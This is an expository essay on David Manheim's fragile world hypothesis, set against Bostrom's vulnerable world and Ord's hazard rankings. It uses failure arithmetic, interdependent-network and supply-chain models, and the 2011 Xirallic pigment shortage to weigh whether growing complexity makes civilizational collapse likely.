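# David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis

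## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the ranking of risks by hazard

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2020, David Manheim proposed that if technological development continues indefinitely and unchecked, it will make civilization's systems so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. This could happen without any single catastrophic invention, because farms, computer networks and supply chains come to depend on one another.

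Manheim was responding to two established ways of thinking about catastrophe. One is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, to which Manheim offered his own as an addendum. The other is the practice of listing dangers by name and ranking them. Both rely on a distinction of scale between existential and global catastrophic risks. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, trace this definition to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of loss of life and well-being on a global scale. That term has no sharp boundary, though writers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity.

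### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that technology policy has been especially careful. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

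His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a discovery secret for long, because other scientists would have made it independently. Governments could not have removed glass, metal and batteries from circulation either. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, many cities are ruined and people live under constant surveillance, while in his pessimistic version order breaks down altogether. Before anyone had done the physics, nobody could have known that nuclear weapons would be hard to make.

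Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

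The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited too. States have no dependable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake.
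- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Manheim introduces the hypothesis as one about an advance that "will by default lead to extinction", though he quotes the fuller wording later in the paper. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold for devastation lower. He wanted to know whether staying in the default condition could turn out badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government, and a disaster well short of extinction would be enough for that. He calls the extinction-level version the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis and sets it aside. The deaths of fifteen percent of today's population, about 1.2 billion people, would pass the usual benchmark for a global catastrophe but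 leave around seven billion alive, so a world could be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and face little risk of extinction.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how an invention leads to devastation. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. The standard example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. No lone attacker would need the power to end civilization, because if anyone could destroy a city, hundreds of people probably would. A weapon that is harder to make can also qualify if it is more destructive, such as a pathogen that took five semi-skilled people a year to produce but could kill billions in a single release. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

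Type-2 vulnerabilities can arise from bad incentives alone, without unusual motives. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have a reason to do it. Bostrom's example is the "safe first strike". If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War and missile launches hard to detect, neither superpower could have counted on retaliating after an attack. The side that struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war. In Type-2b, a great many actors each contribute a little to the damage. The example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. The same emissions cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of 3°C, and each emitter still gains from emitting.

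Type-0 covers cases of bad luck, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and well-coordinated, well-meaning people go ahead with it because they wrongly expect the benefits to exceed the harms. Bostrom imagines a high-energy physics experiment that sets off a reaction converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. The estimated chance of this is negligible, but the analysis behind the estimate could be wrong. The designers of the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

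In all four types, the danger begins when technology makes some destructive act or process possible. Manheim adds a fifth possibility, that white and gray balls might bring down civilization simply by accumulating.

### Bostrom's remedies

The hypothesis could be true without civilization being doomed, because its "unless" clause leaves a way out. Bostrom first rejects two possible ways out. Halting technological development would require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help too little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because one willing user is enough if a technology is sufficiently destructive.

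Bostrom gives more credit to differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible technology eventually arrives, the order matters, because a defense is worth far more if it exists before the corresponding weapon. He would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and would accelerate the monitoring of disease outbreaks. This approach gains time, but it does not solve cases where attack keeps its advantage over defense however far technology advances.

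He therefore turns to preventive policing for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Threats of punishment do not deter people who accept their own destruction, so the state has to intercept them while they are still preparing. To show what that might take, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software passes suspicious activity to human officers. Because such a system would take many years to build, and a dangerous discovery could spread with only hours or days of warning, he argues for developing the capacity in advance, perhaps without using it fully.

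Domestic policing cannot stop a government that has its own reasons to strike first, so Bostrom's remedy for that problem is global governance. A body with real power over states could order them to dismantle the weapons and inspect the results, or compel a free-riding country to cut its emissions. It would also close a gap in domestic policing, since a country that declined to monitor its citizens could become a safe haven for someone building a pathogen. Bostrom thinks policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. Type-0 vulnerabilities are an exception, because by definition even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead with the technology.

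Bostrom leaves open whether the world should adopt these measures. He grants that surveillance could entrench despots and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He also calls the hypothesis itself an open question, but says nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false. This modest claim gives the argument much of its strength, because a reader who cannot rule out a black ball already has some reason to want the capacity to deal with one. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, names a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks that people who disagree over how to govern science often disagree, without saying so, about which of the two worlds they live in.

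### Ranking risks by hazard

The second view is more a working method than a thesis. A hazard is an event or process, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, that can directly set off a catastrophe. Beard and Torres describe an "etiological approach", which sorts risks by their primary cause, traces the chain from cause to catastrophe, and looks for a link to break. Research on nuclear winter in the 1980s traced a chain of this kind, in which war causes firestorms, firestorms lift soot into the stratosphere, the soot blocks sunlight, and harvests fail.

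The best-known product of the method is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimate of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within about a century. The table below takes his main figures from a database compiled by Michael Aird (2020) and from Aird's commentary, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. It also shows the median answers from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, which are in the same database. The two columns measure slightly different things, since Ord counted unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction.

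| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 conference: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | – |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | – |
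| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | about 1 in 5 |

Ord has not replaced these numbers. In a talk four years later, *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he repeated the figures for climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI and said that none had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were running below the worst projections and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to them. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty close to expiry. He found that some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them.

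That update shows one merit of the method. When each hazard is listed separately, a reader can see which estimate a new fact changes and why.

Some of the lines also rest on solid evidence. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* gives Ord's reasoning about natural hazards, which starts from *Homo sapiens* having survived for over 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance would be 82%. So the natural risk is very probably low, and we can conclude this without understanding every asteroid and volcano.

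No such record exists for new technologies, and estimates of their risks vary widely. A 2015 study by Pamlin and Armstrong in Aird's database gives an estimate for asteroids that is within a third of Ord's, but its estimate for engineered organisms is one in a million, against Ord's 1 in 30. Ord warned that each of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird suspected that even this claimed too much precision. The ranking can still hold despite a fair amount of error. Ord put the risk from AI a hundred times above that from nuclear war, so if he had overstated the AI risk and understated the nuclear risk by a factor of three each, AI would still rank about eleven times higher.

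Estimating each risk separately also helps to show where people disagree. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which subject experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, put it at 1%. For engineered pathogens alone, the experts' figure was about 1% and the superforecasters' answers imply about 0.1%. Roughly four-fifths of the gap between the groups must therefore come from risks other than engineered pathogens.

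The most practical argument for ranking risks by hazard is that naming a hazard helps people find specific ways to reduce it. Ord recommends sequencing all the genetic material in waste water to detect new pathogens early, and cleaning indoor air with filters and germicidal ultraviolet light. Both ideas come from knowing how diseases spread, and someone asked only to make civilization safer would not think of them.

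### Hazard and vulnerability

A system's vulnerability is the set of properties that determine how much damage a given hazard does to it. Manheim gives the example of a factory in Japan that made pigments for car paint and was shut down by the 2011 tsunami. Carmakers had worked to protect themselves against supply chain failures and bought metallic paint from various suppliers, but all of those suppliers bought their pigment from that factory.

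The tsunami was the hazard, and the vulnerability was the carmakers' shared dependence on one plant, which they had not noticed. If the paint companies had bought from several factories, the same wave would have done the car industry little harm. Because they relied on one, a fire at the plant could have done as much harm as the wave. The case is also a small example of systemic risk, the risk that the failure of one part spreads and brings down a larger system, although here the only loss was a supply of shiny paint.

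A defender of hazard rankings can reply that the estimates already account for vulnerability. The chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is the chance of such a war multiplied by the chance that humanity fails to survive or recover from it, and the second factor depends on vulnerability. Ord reasoned this way. One reason he gave for not rating nuclear war higher was that scientists knew of no pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. The reply is sound for each risk in the table taken individually. But the same power grids, food supplies and governments help determine the second factor for every risk, so if those systems become more fragile, many of the estimates should rise together.

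## Manheim's argument from complexity to collapse

Manheim argues that these shared systems will, by default, become more fragile as technology advances. A fragile system, in this sense, tends to fail badly under shocks, especially ones its designers did not expect. Builders prefer efficiency to resilience, so individual systems grow fragile. Those systems then become so dependent on one another that a failure in one can bring down the rest.

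### From an urn to a landscape

Bostrom's urn is too simple for this argument because each ball's color is fixed before anyone reaches in, and drawing one ball doesn't affect the others. Manheim replaces the urn with the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, a problem from machine learning. A gambler with a limited supply of coins faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A cautious gambler finds a machine that pays two to one slightly more than half the time and stays there. A bolder gambler keeps trying other machines, and earns far more if one pays fifty to one a quarter of the time, but wastes coins if none does.

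The gambler can lose only money, so Manheim next imagines a robot searching a dangerous landscape for rewards, which represent new technologies. A black ball is now a fatal trap somewhere in the terrain, and differential technological development is a fence around the areas most likely to contain one. But the robot can also come to harm where there are no traps. It may dig too deep, or disturb the ground so much that its next step starts an avalanche. This represents the "fifth possibility" that Manheim adds to Bostrom's four, in which harmless or mixed inventions accumulate and, "without strong forces pushing in the opposite direction", civilization collapses by default.

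If he is right, proving that the urn contains no black ball would not show that the world is safe. Bostrom's full statement allows for this, because it concerns "a set of capabilities" rather than one invention. In the abstract of the published paper, Manheim accordingly calls fragility "a subclass or example" of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. But it is an imperfect example, because Manheim predicts complete collapse, which is far worse than Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and his hypothesis has no "unless" clause about policing and governance.

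### Two wordings of the hypothesis

The idea dates from a draft of December 16, 2018, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018). In it, Manheim predicted that fragility would rise until "ever-smaller shocks", of a kind that can cause partial failures, were increasingly likely to cause complete collapse. The chance of such a shock would then approach certainty. In the 2020 paper, Manheim wrote more briefly that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will rise until "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty".

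The shorter 2020 wording of the hypothesis still includes rising fragility but omits the reason it makes a fatal shock more likely. Small shocks are common and large ones are rare, so if the shock needed to bring down civilization keeps getting smaller, an ordinary one will eventually be enough.

### Why more parts mean more failures

New technologies build on older ones, so over time each depends on more of the others to work. Manheim illustrates this with farming. An efficient farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make plows and horseshoes, and animals to pull the plows. Losing any of these could eventually stop the work. But the farm needed few inputs, many of them had substitutes, and a farmer in trouble could borrow from neighbors, who were often not in trouble at the same time.

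A modern farm needs satellites to locate its machines, chips to control them, factories to make the chips, and remote servers to analyze images of the fields. Manheim's 2018 draft also lists futures markets, which farmers use to hedge their risks so that they can get loans. If servers go down, a corn farm may be unable to irrigate, and a dairy farm that keeps its stock records in an online service may run out of feed. Manheim thinks the danger is probably not critical yet, but he thinks dependence is growing and farms can lose the ability to fall back on older methods.

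He then gives a simple formula for a system-of-systems, meaning a set of separately built systems that depend on one another. Suppose every component is essential, component *i* fails with probability Fᵢ in a given period, and the failures are independent. The whole works only if every component works, so its chance of failure is:

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms (1 − Fᵢ) for all the components are multiplied together. Manheim gives no numbers for the formula. The figures below, including those for backups, are illustrative and assume that each component has a 2% chance of failing in a year.

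| System | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 essential components | 5.9% |
| 50 essential components | 63.6% |
| 50 components, each with an independent backup | 2.0% |
| 50 components, where a tenth of each one's failures also disable its backup | about 11% |

With three components, the chance that all of them work is 0.98³, or 94.1%. With fifty, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%. The fifty-part system is far less reliable than its average part, although its failure rate is below the sum of the individual rates. Adding parts need not make a system fail more often if the parts also become more reliable, but to make the fifty-part system as reliable as the three-part one, engineers would have to cut each component's failure rate from 2% to about 0.12%.

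Backups look like a cheaper solution. If a component and its backup fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. The last row of the table drops the assumption of independence. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the usual way to do this, the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicates. At a beta of 0.1, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 430, nearly six times the figure for independent backups but still far below the 1 in 50 chance of losing a component with no backup.

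One tenth is high but realistic. The checklist in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, gives between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Separating components lowers the figure. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures at American nuclear plants, the federal nuclear regulator (NRC) found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units.

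Real dependencies are more complex than those in the formula. Manheim cites mathematical work on interdependent networks, which also suggests that where failures can spread, the whole can be far more likely to fail than its average part. He accepts that modern computer networks are not fragile in this way, because engineers designed them to survive faults. He concludes that nobody should expect a system to be resilient unless someone designed it to be.

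### The assumptions about single systems

Whether designers will keep building in enough resilience depends on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false.

Manheim assumes that new technology will keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. This assumption allows some technologies to be no more fragile than the ones they replace, and it fails only if the trend reverses in every critical system. He mentions fault-tolerant distributed computing as an exception, since it arguably improves both efficiency and robustness.

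He also assumes that society will not become so rich that resilience costs almost nothing. The engineer Eric Drexler has described a future, "Paretotopia", in which resources outgrow demand and people could easily afford to make everything robust. But growth does not guarantee this. In the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of a world populated by simulated human minds, intense competition uses up the surplus that could have paid for safety.

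Manheim thinks his most critical assumption is that fragility will stay hard to identify. If engineers could foresee each failure, they could add a specific backup for it and would not need expensive general resilience. Data storage already works this way. Disks fail often and predictably, so designers keep redundant copies. But they plan for the faults they expect, and they keep only as many copies as they need to meet a target. Human organizations make up for some of what the machines lack by sharing information and spreading decisions among many people. Manheim expects this help to shrink as automation removes people from the process.

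Forests and reefs seem to be counterexamples, since they are extremely complex and often recover from shocks. Manheim answers with the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who in 1973 described resilience as emerging from an ecosystem as a whole. Many different species can fill the same role, so if one is lost, others can still fill it. Engineers usually rely on one system and a nearly identical backup. Programmers go further and "refactor" their code, replacing several routines that do the same job with a single one. This makes the program easier to maintain and probably reduces the number of bugs, but any bug left in the shared routine affects every function that uses it.

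This preference for uniformity has a practical basis. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend diverse hardware and software as a defense against common-cause failure, but note that some industries avoid it because mixed equipment is more complex and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. A uniform system may well fail less often but be more likely to fail everywhere at once. Manheim doubts that market competition will supply the variety that individual designers leave out, because global markets are consolidating and large, complex firms can spread risk instead of diversifying it, as the banks did in 2007.

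### From failure to collapse

People can repair a fragile system after it fails, or go back to what they used before. In Manheim's argument, failures end in collapse only if three further conditions hold.

Manheim's argument requires that society be unable to return to simpler systems because of path dependence, in which earlier choices remove later options. Farmers scrap old equipment, and techniques disappear when older workers leave. Old software often runs only inside an emulator, which needs a new computer, and the production lines for the old computers are gone. Manheim's 2018 draft gives a hypothetical example in which one internet protocol needs a second in order to run, and engineers can set up the second only by using the first. The network works because each protocol existed before the other depended on it. After a total shutdown, neither could start, and engineers would have to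 mail the older software to every site, which they could do only if the mail and telephones did not depend on the network.

Failures must also be rare enough for complexity to build up between them. If a system failed as soon as it became unsafe, its operators could go back one step, though with difficulty. Manheim fears that failure will come only "4 or 5 steps past that point", when the earlier versions no longer work with anything around them. He notes that serious security flaws in software can go undiscovered through many versions, until every version without the flaw is obsolete.

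Finally, failures must spread from system to system or strike many systems at once. This can happen when systems share a supplier, as with the pigment factory on a small scale, or a method. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of security flaws in computer processors. Different manufacturers' chips had closely related flaws because they all saved time by guessing which instructions would come next. Manheim concedes that without such correlations his argument would not extend to complete collapse, since several independent disasters would almost never coincide.

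Correlation between failures can make a system safer. If the fifty components in the table failed only together, the system would fail in 2% of years instead of 63.6%. Correlation is harmful among things that are supposed to replace one another, such as a component and its backup, or two neighboring farms. The hypothesis therefore requires the substitutes for critical systems to become more alike or disappear, not just a growing number of connections.

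### Why firms buy too little safety

Manheim expects companies to spend money on preventing failures in their systems. But he argues that they will spend too little, because the resilience of the whole economy is a public good that benefits everyone, regardless of who pays for it. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, however much damage its failure does to others.

Suppose a firm is worth $100 million and its collapse would cost other people another $900 million. A backup system costs $3 million and lowers the chance of collapse by one percentage point. The firm doesn't buy it because the backup is worth only $1 million to the firm, even though it is worth $10 million to society. Bostrom's scenario of worse global warming has the same structure. The argument would fail only if firms cared more about systemic risk than their own interests justify.

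This is ordinary economics and hard to dispute, but it shows only that resilience will be lower than it should be, while the hypothesis requires resilience to fall. An economy could underinvest in safety every year and still become safer, if safety got cheaper quickly enough. To argue that resilience will fall, Manheim has to rely on his assumption that efficiency will keep taking priority over it.

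Manheim argues that moderate spending on safety can make later failures larger, a problem his 2018 draft called a "complexity overhang". Small failures are useful because they expose weaknesses, attract attention and bring in money for repairs. A firm that prevents most of them loses those warnings and keeps adding dependencies. If the number of businesses that rely on a service doubles every decade, a first failure after forty years will affect eight times as many businesses as a first failure after ten.

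This is in some tension with the failure formula, which implies that adding parts makes failures more frequent. Frequent failures would provide the warnings that stop complexity from building up. The argument works only if failures are rare enough to let complexity grow but very large when they occur.

The example with backups shows how this could happen. Imperfect backups cut the annual chance of failure from 63.6% to about 11%, and around 86% of the remaining risk comes from causes that disable a component and its backup together. The operators see far fewer failures, and those they do see are mostly ones their precautions cannot stop. But the arithmetic does not show that these failures would be big enough to end a civilization. Manheim also does not rule out the possibility that medium-sized failures would occur regularly, bad enough to force repairs but mild enough to survive.

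### Does collapse approach certainty?

Let hₜ be the chance that civilization collapses in year *t*, given that it has lasted until then. The chance of surviving a series of years is the product of the chances of surviving each one, ∏(1 − hₜ). Under any constant risk, however small, this product approaches zero over time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and for 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000. In *Survival Strategies*, a mathematical study of how anything might last forever, Eubanks (2008) concludes that under a constant risk the probability of surviving forever is exactly zero.

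So even weak assumptions make collapse certain over an indefinite future. A world of sturdy, self-sufficient villages would also eventually collapse if it had a fixed yearly chance of being hit by a large enough asteroid. Manheim's hypothesis adds something new only if fragility raises the yearly risk of collapse, hₜ, or stops it from falling when it otherwise would. The illustrative cases below all start from a risk of 0.1% a year.

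| How the annual risk changes | Time until the chance of survival falls to half | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | about 690 years | 0 |
| Grows by 2% of its value each year | about 136 years | 0 |
| Shrinks by 1% of its value each year | never | about 90% |

The first two cases both end in certain collapse, but one leaves several more centuries to do something about it. Manheim gives reasons to expect the risk to rise but doesn't estimate how fast, so we can't tell from his argument whether collapse is likely in a hundred years or in a hundred thousand.

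The third case shows that collapse is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. If the risk were 0.1% in the first year, half the first year's risk in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, it would shrink forever but collapse would still be certain, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. For existential catastrophe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that survival is possible only if the risk summed over all future time is finite.

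Redundancy is one way to meet that condition. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on a drive with a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another drive every year and rebuilds any that break. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. But if some event also has a constant yearly chance, however small, of destroying every drive at once, that figure drops to zero. Manheim is concerned about correlated failure for the same reason, since the number of backups matters little if one cause can disable them all.

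A civilization has no copies of itself. Eubanks argues that a system without copies can last only by getting steadily better at predicting its environment. Much of a technological civilization's environment is its own machinery, so its survival depends heavily on whether fragility stays hard to identify.

Wealth might also reduce the risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so the planner chooses more safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. Stopping technological development doesn't prevent catastrophe in their model, because a society that stagnates at a positive level of risk will eventually suffer one. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the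 growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

Their planner weighs the risk to everyone. Manheim argues that resilience is a public good and that nobody plays this role for it, since each firm pays only to protect itself. A rich government could afford to act as the planner, but it would still have to find the weak points before they failed.

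## Evidence for and against the steps in the argument

### Interdependence and large failures

To find weak points before they fail, a government needs to know whether they lie inside individual systems or in the links between them. Manheim's claim that failures spread through those links rests partly on a mathematical model. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer, and each computer draws its electricity from one station. Within each network, links join the nodes (the stations or the computers) at random. A node works only if it belongs to its network's main connected cluster and the node it depends on also works.

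Suppose some power stations fail. The computers they supply then fail too. The losses cut other stations off from the main grid, so those stations and their computers also stop. The computer network then starts to break up, which shuts down more stations. The cascade ends when no more stations or computers fail, or when none are left.

A single random network keeps a large working cluster as long as its surviving nodes average more than one link each. Two coupled networks need an average of about 2.45 links per surviving node. The table shows results from the model's equations for very large networks whose nodes start with an average of four links.

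| Nodes that fail at first | Nodes still working in a single network | Nodes still working in each coupled network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

After a small loss, the coupled networks work almost as well as the single network. But somewhere between 38% and 40% loss, they go from partly working to not working at all, while the single network shrinks smoothly. An operator who had seen only small failures would have little warning of this drop. This supports Manheim's fear that experience with minor failures does not prepare people for a major one.

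Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, for the same average number of links, coupled networks are more vulnerable when some nodes have many more links than others. A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well, but in coupled networks a hub may depend on a poorly connected node that is easy to cut off.

The model's assumptions are pessimistic, since every node depends on another, no node has a backup, and nobody repairs anything. *Interdependent networks* (2010) relaxes the first assumption and finds that the collapse becomes gradual rather than sudden if few enough nodes depend on the other network. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports simulations of networks laid out as flat grids, in which any dependence between the two made the collapse abrupt. With full dependence, the pair collapsed once about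 17% of nodes had failed, compared with 41% for a single grid. Power lines and water pipes, like the links in a grid, mostly connect nearby places, so the flat grid may be more realistic.

Still, losing 17% of all nodes at once is a very large shock. These models show that coupling lets a smaller shock cause collapse, but they don't estimate how often such a shock would happen.

Links can also prevent failures. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models power grids that can pass excess load to their neighbors. A few connections make a grid's largest cascades rarer, because the neighbors absorb some of the load. Too many connections make these cascades more common, because the neighbors pass on their own overloads and each new connection adds load to the whole system. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*,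 found a similar trade-off among banks. Dense connections make the banking system more stable when losses are small, but spread the damage when losses exceed a certain size. Food trade seems to behave similarly. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, describe it as resilient to minor disruptions but vulnerable to major ones.

A more connected world could have fewer bad years, but its worst year could be more severe. That pattern fits Manheim's argument better than his simple failure formula does. In the power-grid model, however, more interdependence makes each grid safer, up to an optimal level.

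### Supply chains on a precipice

The network models leave out people who see a risk and pay to reduce it, but *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) includes them. In its model of an economy, each product needs several customized inputs, and a firm has several possible suppliers for each input. The firm can produce only if, for every input, at least one supplier can produce it and delivers it.

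Let *m* be the number of inputs, *n* the number of possible suppliers for each, and *x* the chance that any one supply relationship works. If a share *r* of suppliers can produce, the chance that a firm can produce is:

(1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here *xr* is the chance that a given supplier can produce and delivers, and (1 − xr)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* suppliers of an input fail to deliver. The outer power is *m* because the firm needs all *m* inputs. In a very long supply chain, firms and their suppliers are in the same position, so the share of working firms must settle at a value of *r* for which the formula gives back *r*.

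When each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, about 97% of firms can produce if 90% of relationships work. If 85% work, about 86% of firms can produce. If 84% work, none can, because the only solution left is zero. Elliott and colleagues call this drop a precipice.

More complex products move the precipice closer. Adding a third input raises the reliability that relationships need to keep production going from about 84% to about 90%. Adding a third supplier for each input instead lowers it to about 65%, and adding both lowers it to about 73%. Complexity therefore increases fragility, as Manheim expects, but diversifying suppliers can more than offset this, provided the suppliers don't share a hidden weak point. There is no precipice if firms can buy every input from whichever suppliers are working, or if they need only one customized input.

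Firms in the model can also pay to make their relationships more reliable. In the working version, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) give examples from New York clothing manufacturers, who visited suppliers' premises and questioned odd instructions to catch mistakes. How much firms spend depends on productivity, which here means the value of output relative to the cost of maintaining relationships:

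- At low productivity, investment isn't worthwhile and complex production fails.
- At intermediate productivity, firms invest just enough to reach the precipice. A slight shock to all relationships, such as tighter credit or a backlog in the commercial courts, can then stop production.
- At high productivity, firms stay safely above the precipice.

Fragility is therefore greatest in the middle. It does not rise steadily as an economy becomes more productive.

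Firms stop investing in their supply relationships at a point where a little more spending would bring an enormous gain in safety. They do so because each relies on the others. A firm with dependable suppliers needs only one working relationship per input, so it can save money by investing less in each relationship. A planner acting for society would always spend more, which supports Manheim's public-good argument.

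The model gives less support to his claim that fragility keeps rising. If technology only raised productivity, it would eventually move the economy out of the dangerous middle range. For Manheim to be right, growing complexity has to keep returning the economy to that range. Competition could contribute to this, because high profits attract new firms, which lowers profits and leads firms to spend less on their relationships until the economy reaches the precipice again. One fragile product is also enough to endanger every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly. But Elliott and colleagues do not measure whether real economies are in the dangerous range, and the collapse in their model assumes that firms have no time to adjust after the shock.

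### Do failures lead to repairs?

Manheim's pigment factory shows how firms behave when they do have time. The German company Merck owned the factory, in Onahama on Japan's east coast. CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) reports that it was the only factory in the world producing Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter. Ford, Chrysler, Toyota and General Motors used the pigment, and carmakers restricted orders for some colors.

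The tsunami was only part of the reason the factory closed. The earthquake did some damage, but SCI's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011) attributes the closure mainly to the loss of electricity and other utilities and to the threat from damaged reactors at the nearby Fukushima nuclear plant. Because failures in other systems kept the factory shut, the case is a better example of interdependence than Manheim's summary suggests.

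The Xirallic shortage is also an example of quick repair. Production resumed on May 8, about eight weeks after the earthquake, and regular output returned in June, as WardsAuto reported in *Ford Mitigates Paint Shortages*. According to *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan*, Merck planned to add capacity in Germany by the end of the year so that it would no longer depend on one site. Buyers were hardly affected in the meantime. Two weeks after the earthquake, a Ford spokesman told Pope (2011) that dealers had enough red and black cars in stock (*Ford Says Paint Shortage Poses No Problems*).

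The failure exposed a hidden dependency, and Merck responded by planning a second source. But it could repair its plant because the rest of the economy was still working. Engineers could restore the electricity, and carmakers could turn to other paints. A failure that disabled the power supply, the engineers' transport and the alternative suppliers together would be much harder to repair, and we can't tell from the Onahama case how likely such a failure is.

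Dependence on shared second-tier suppliers was not unusual. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same second-tier suppliers. But the figure describes one moment, and the hypothesis holds only if that percentage rises or the consequences of sharing suppliers get worse.

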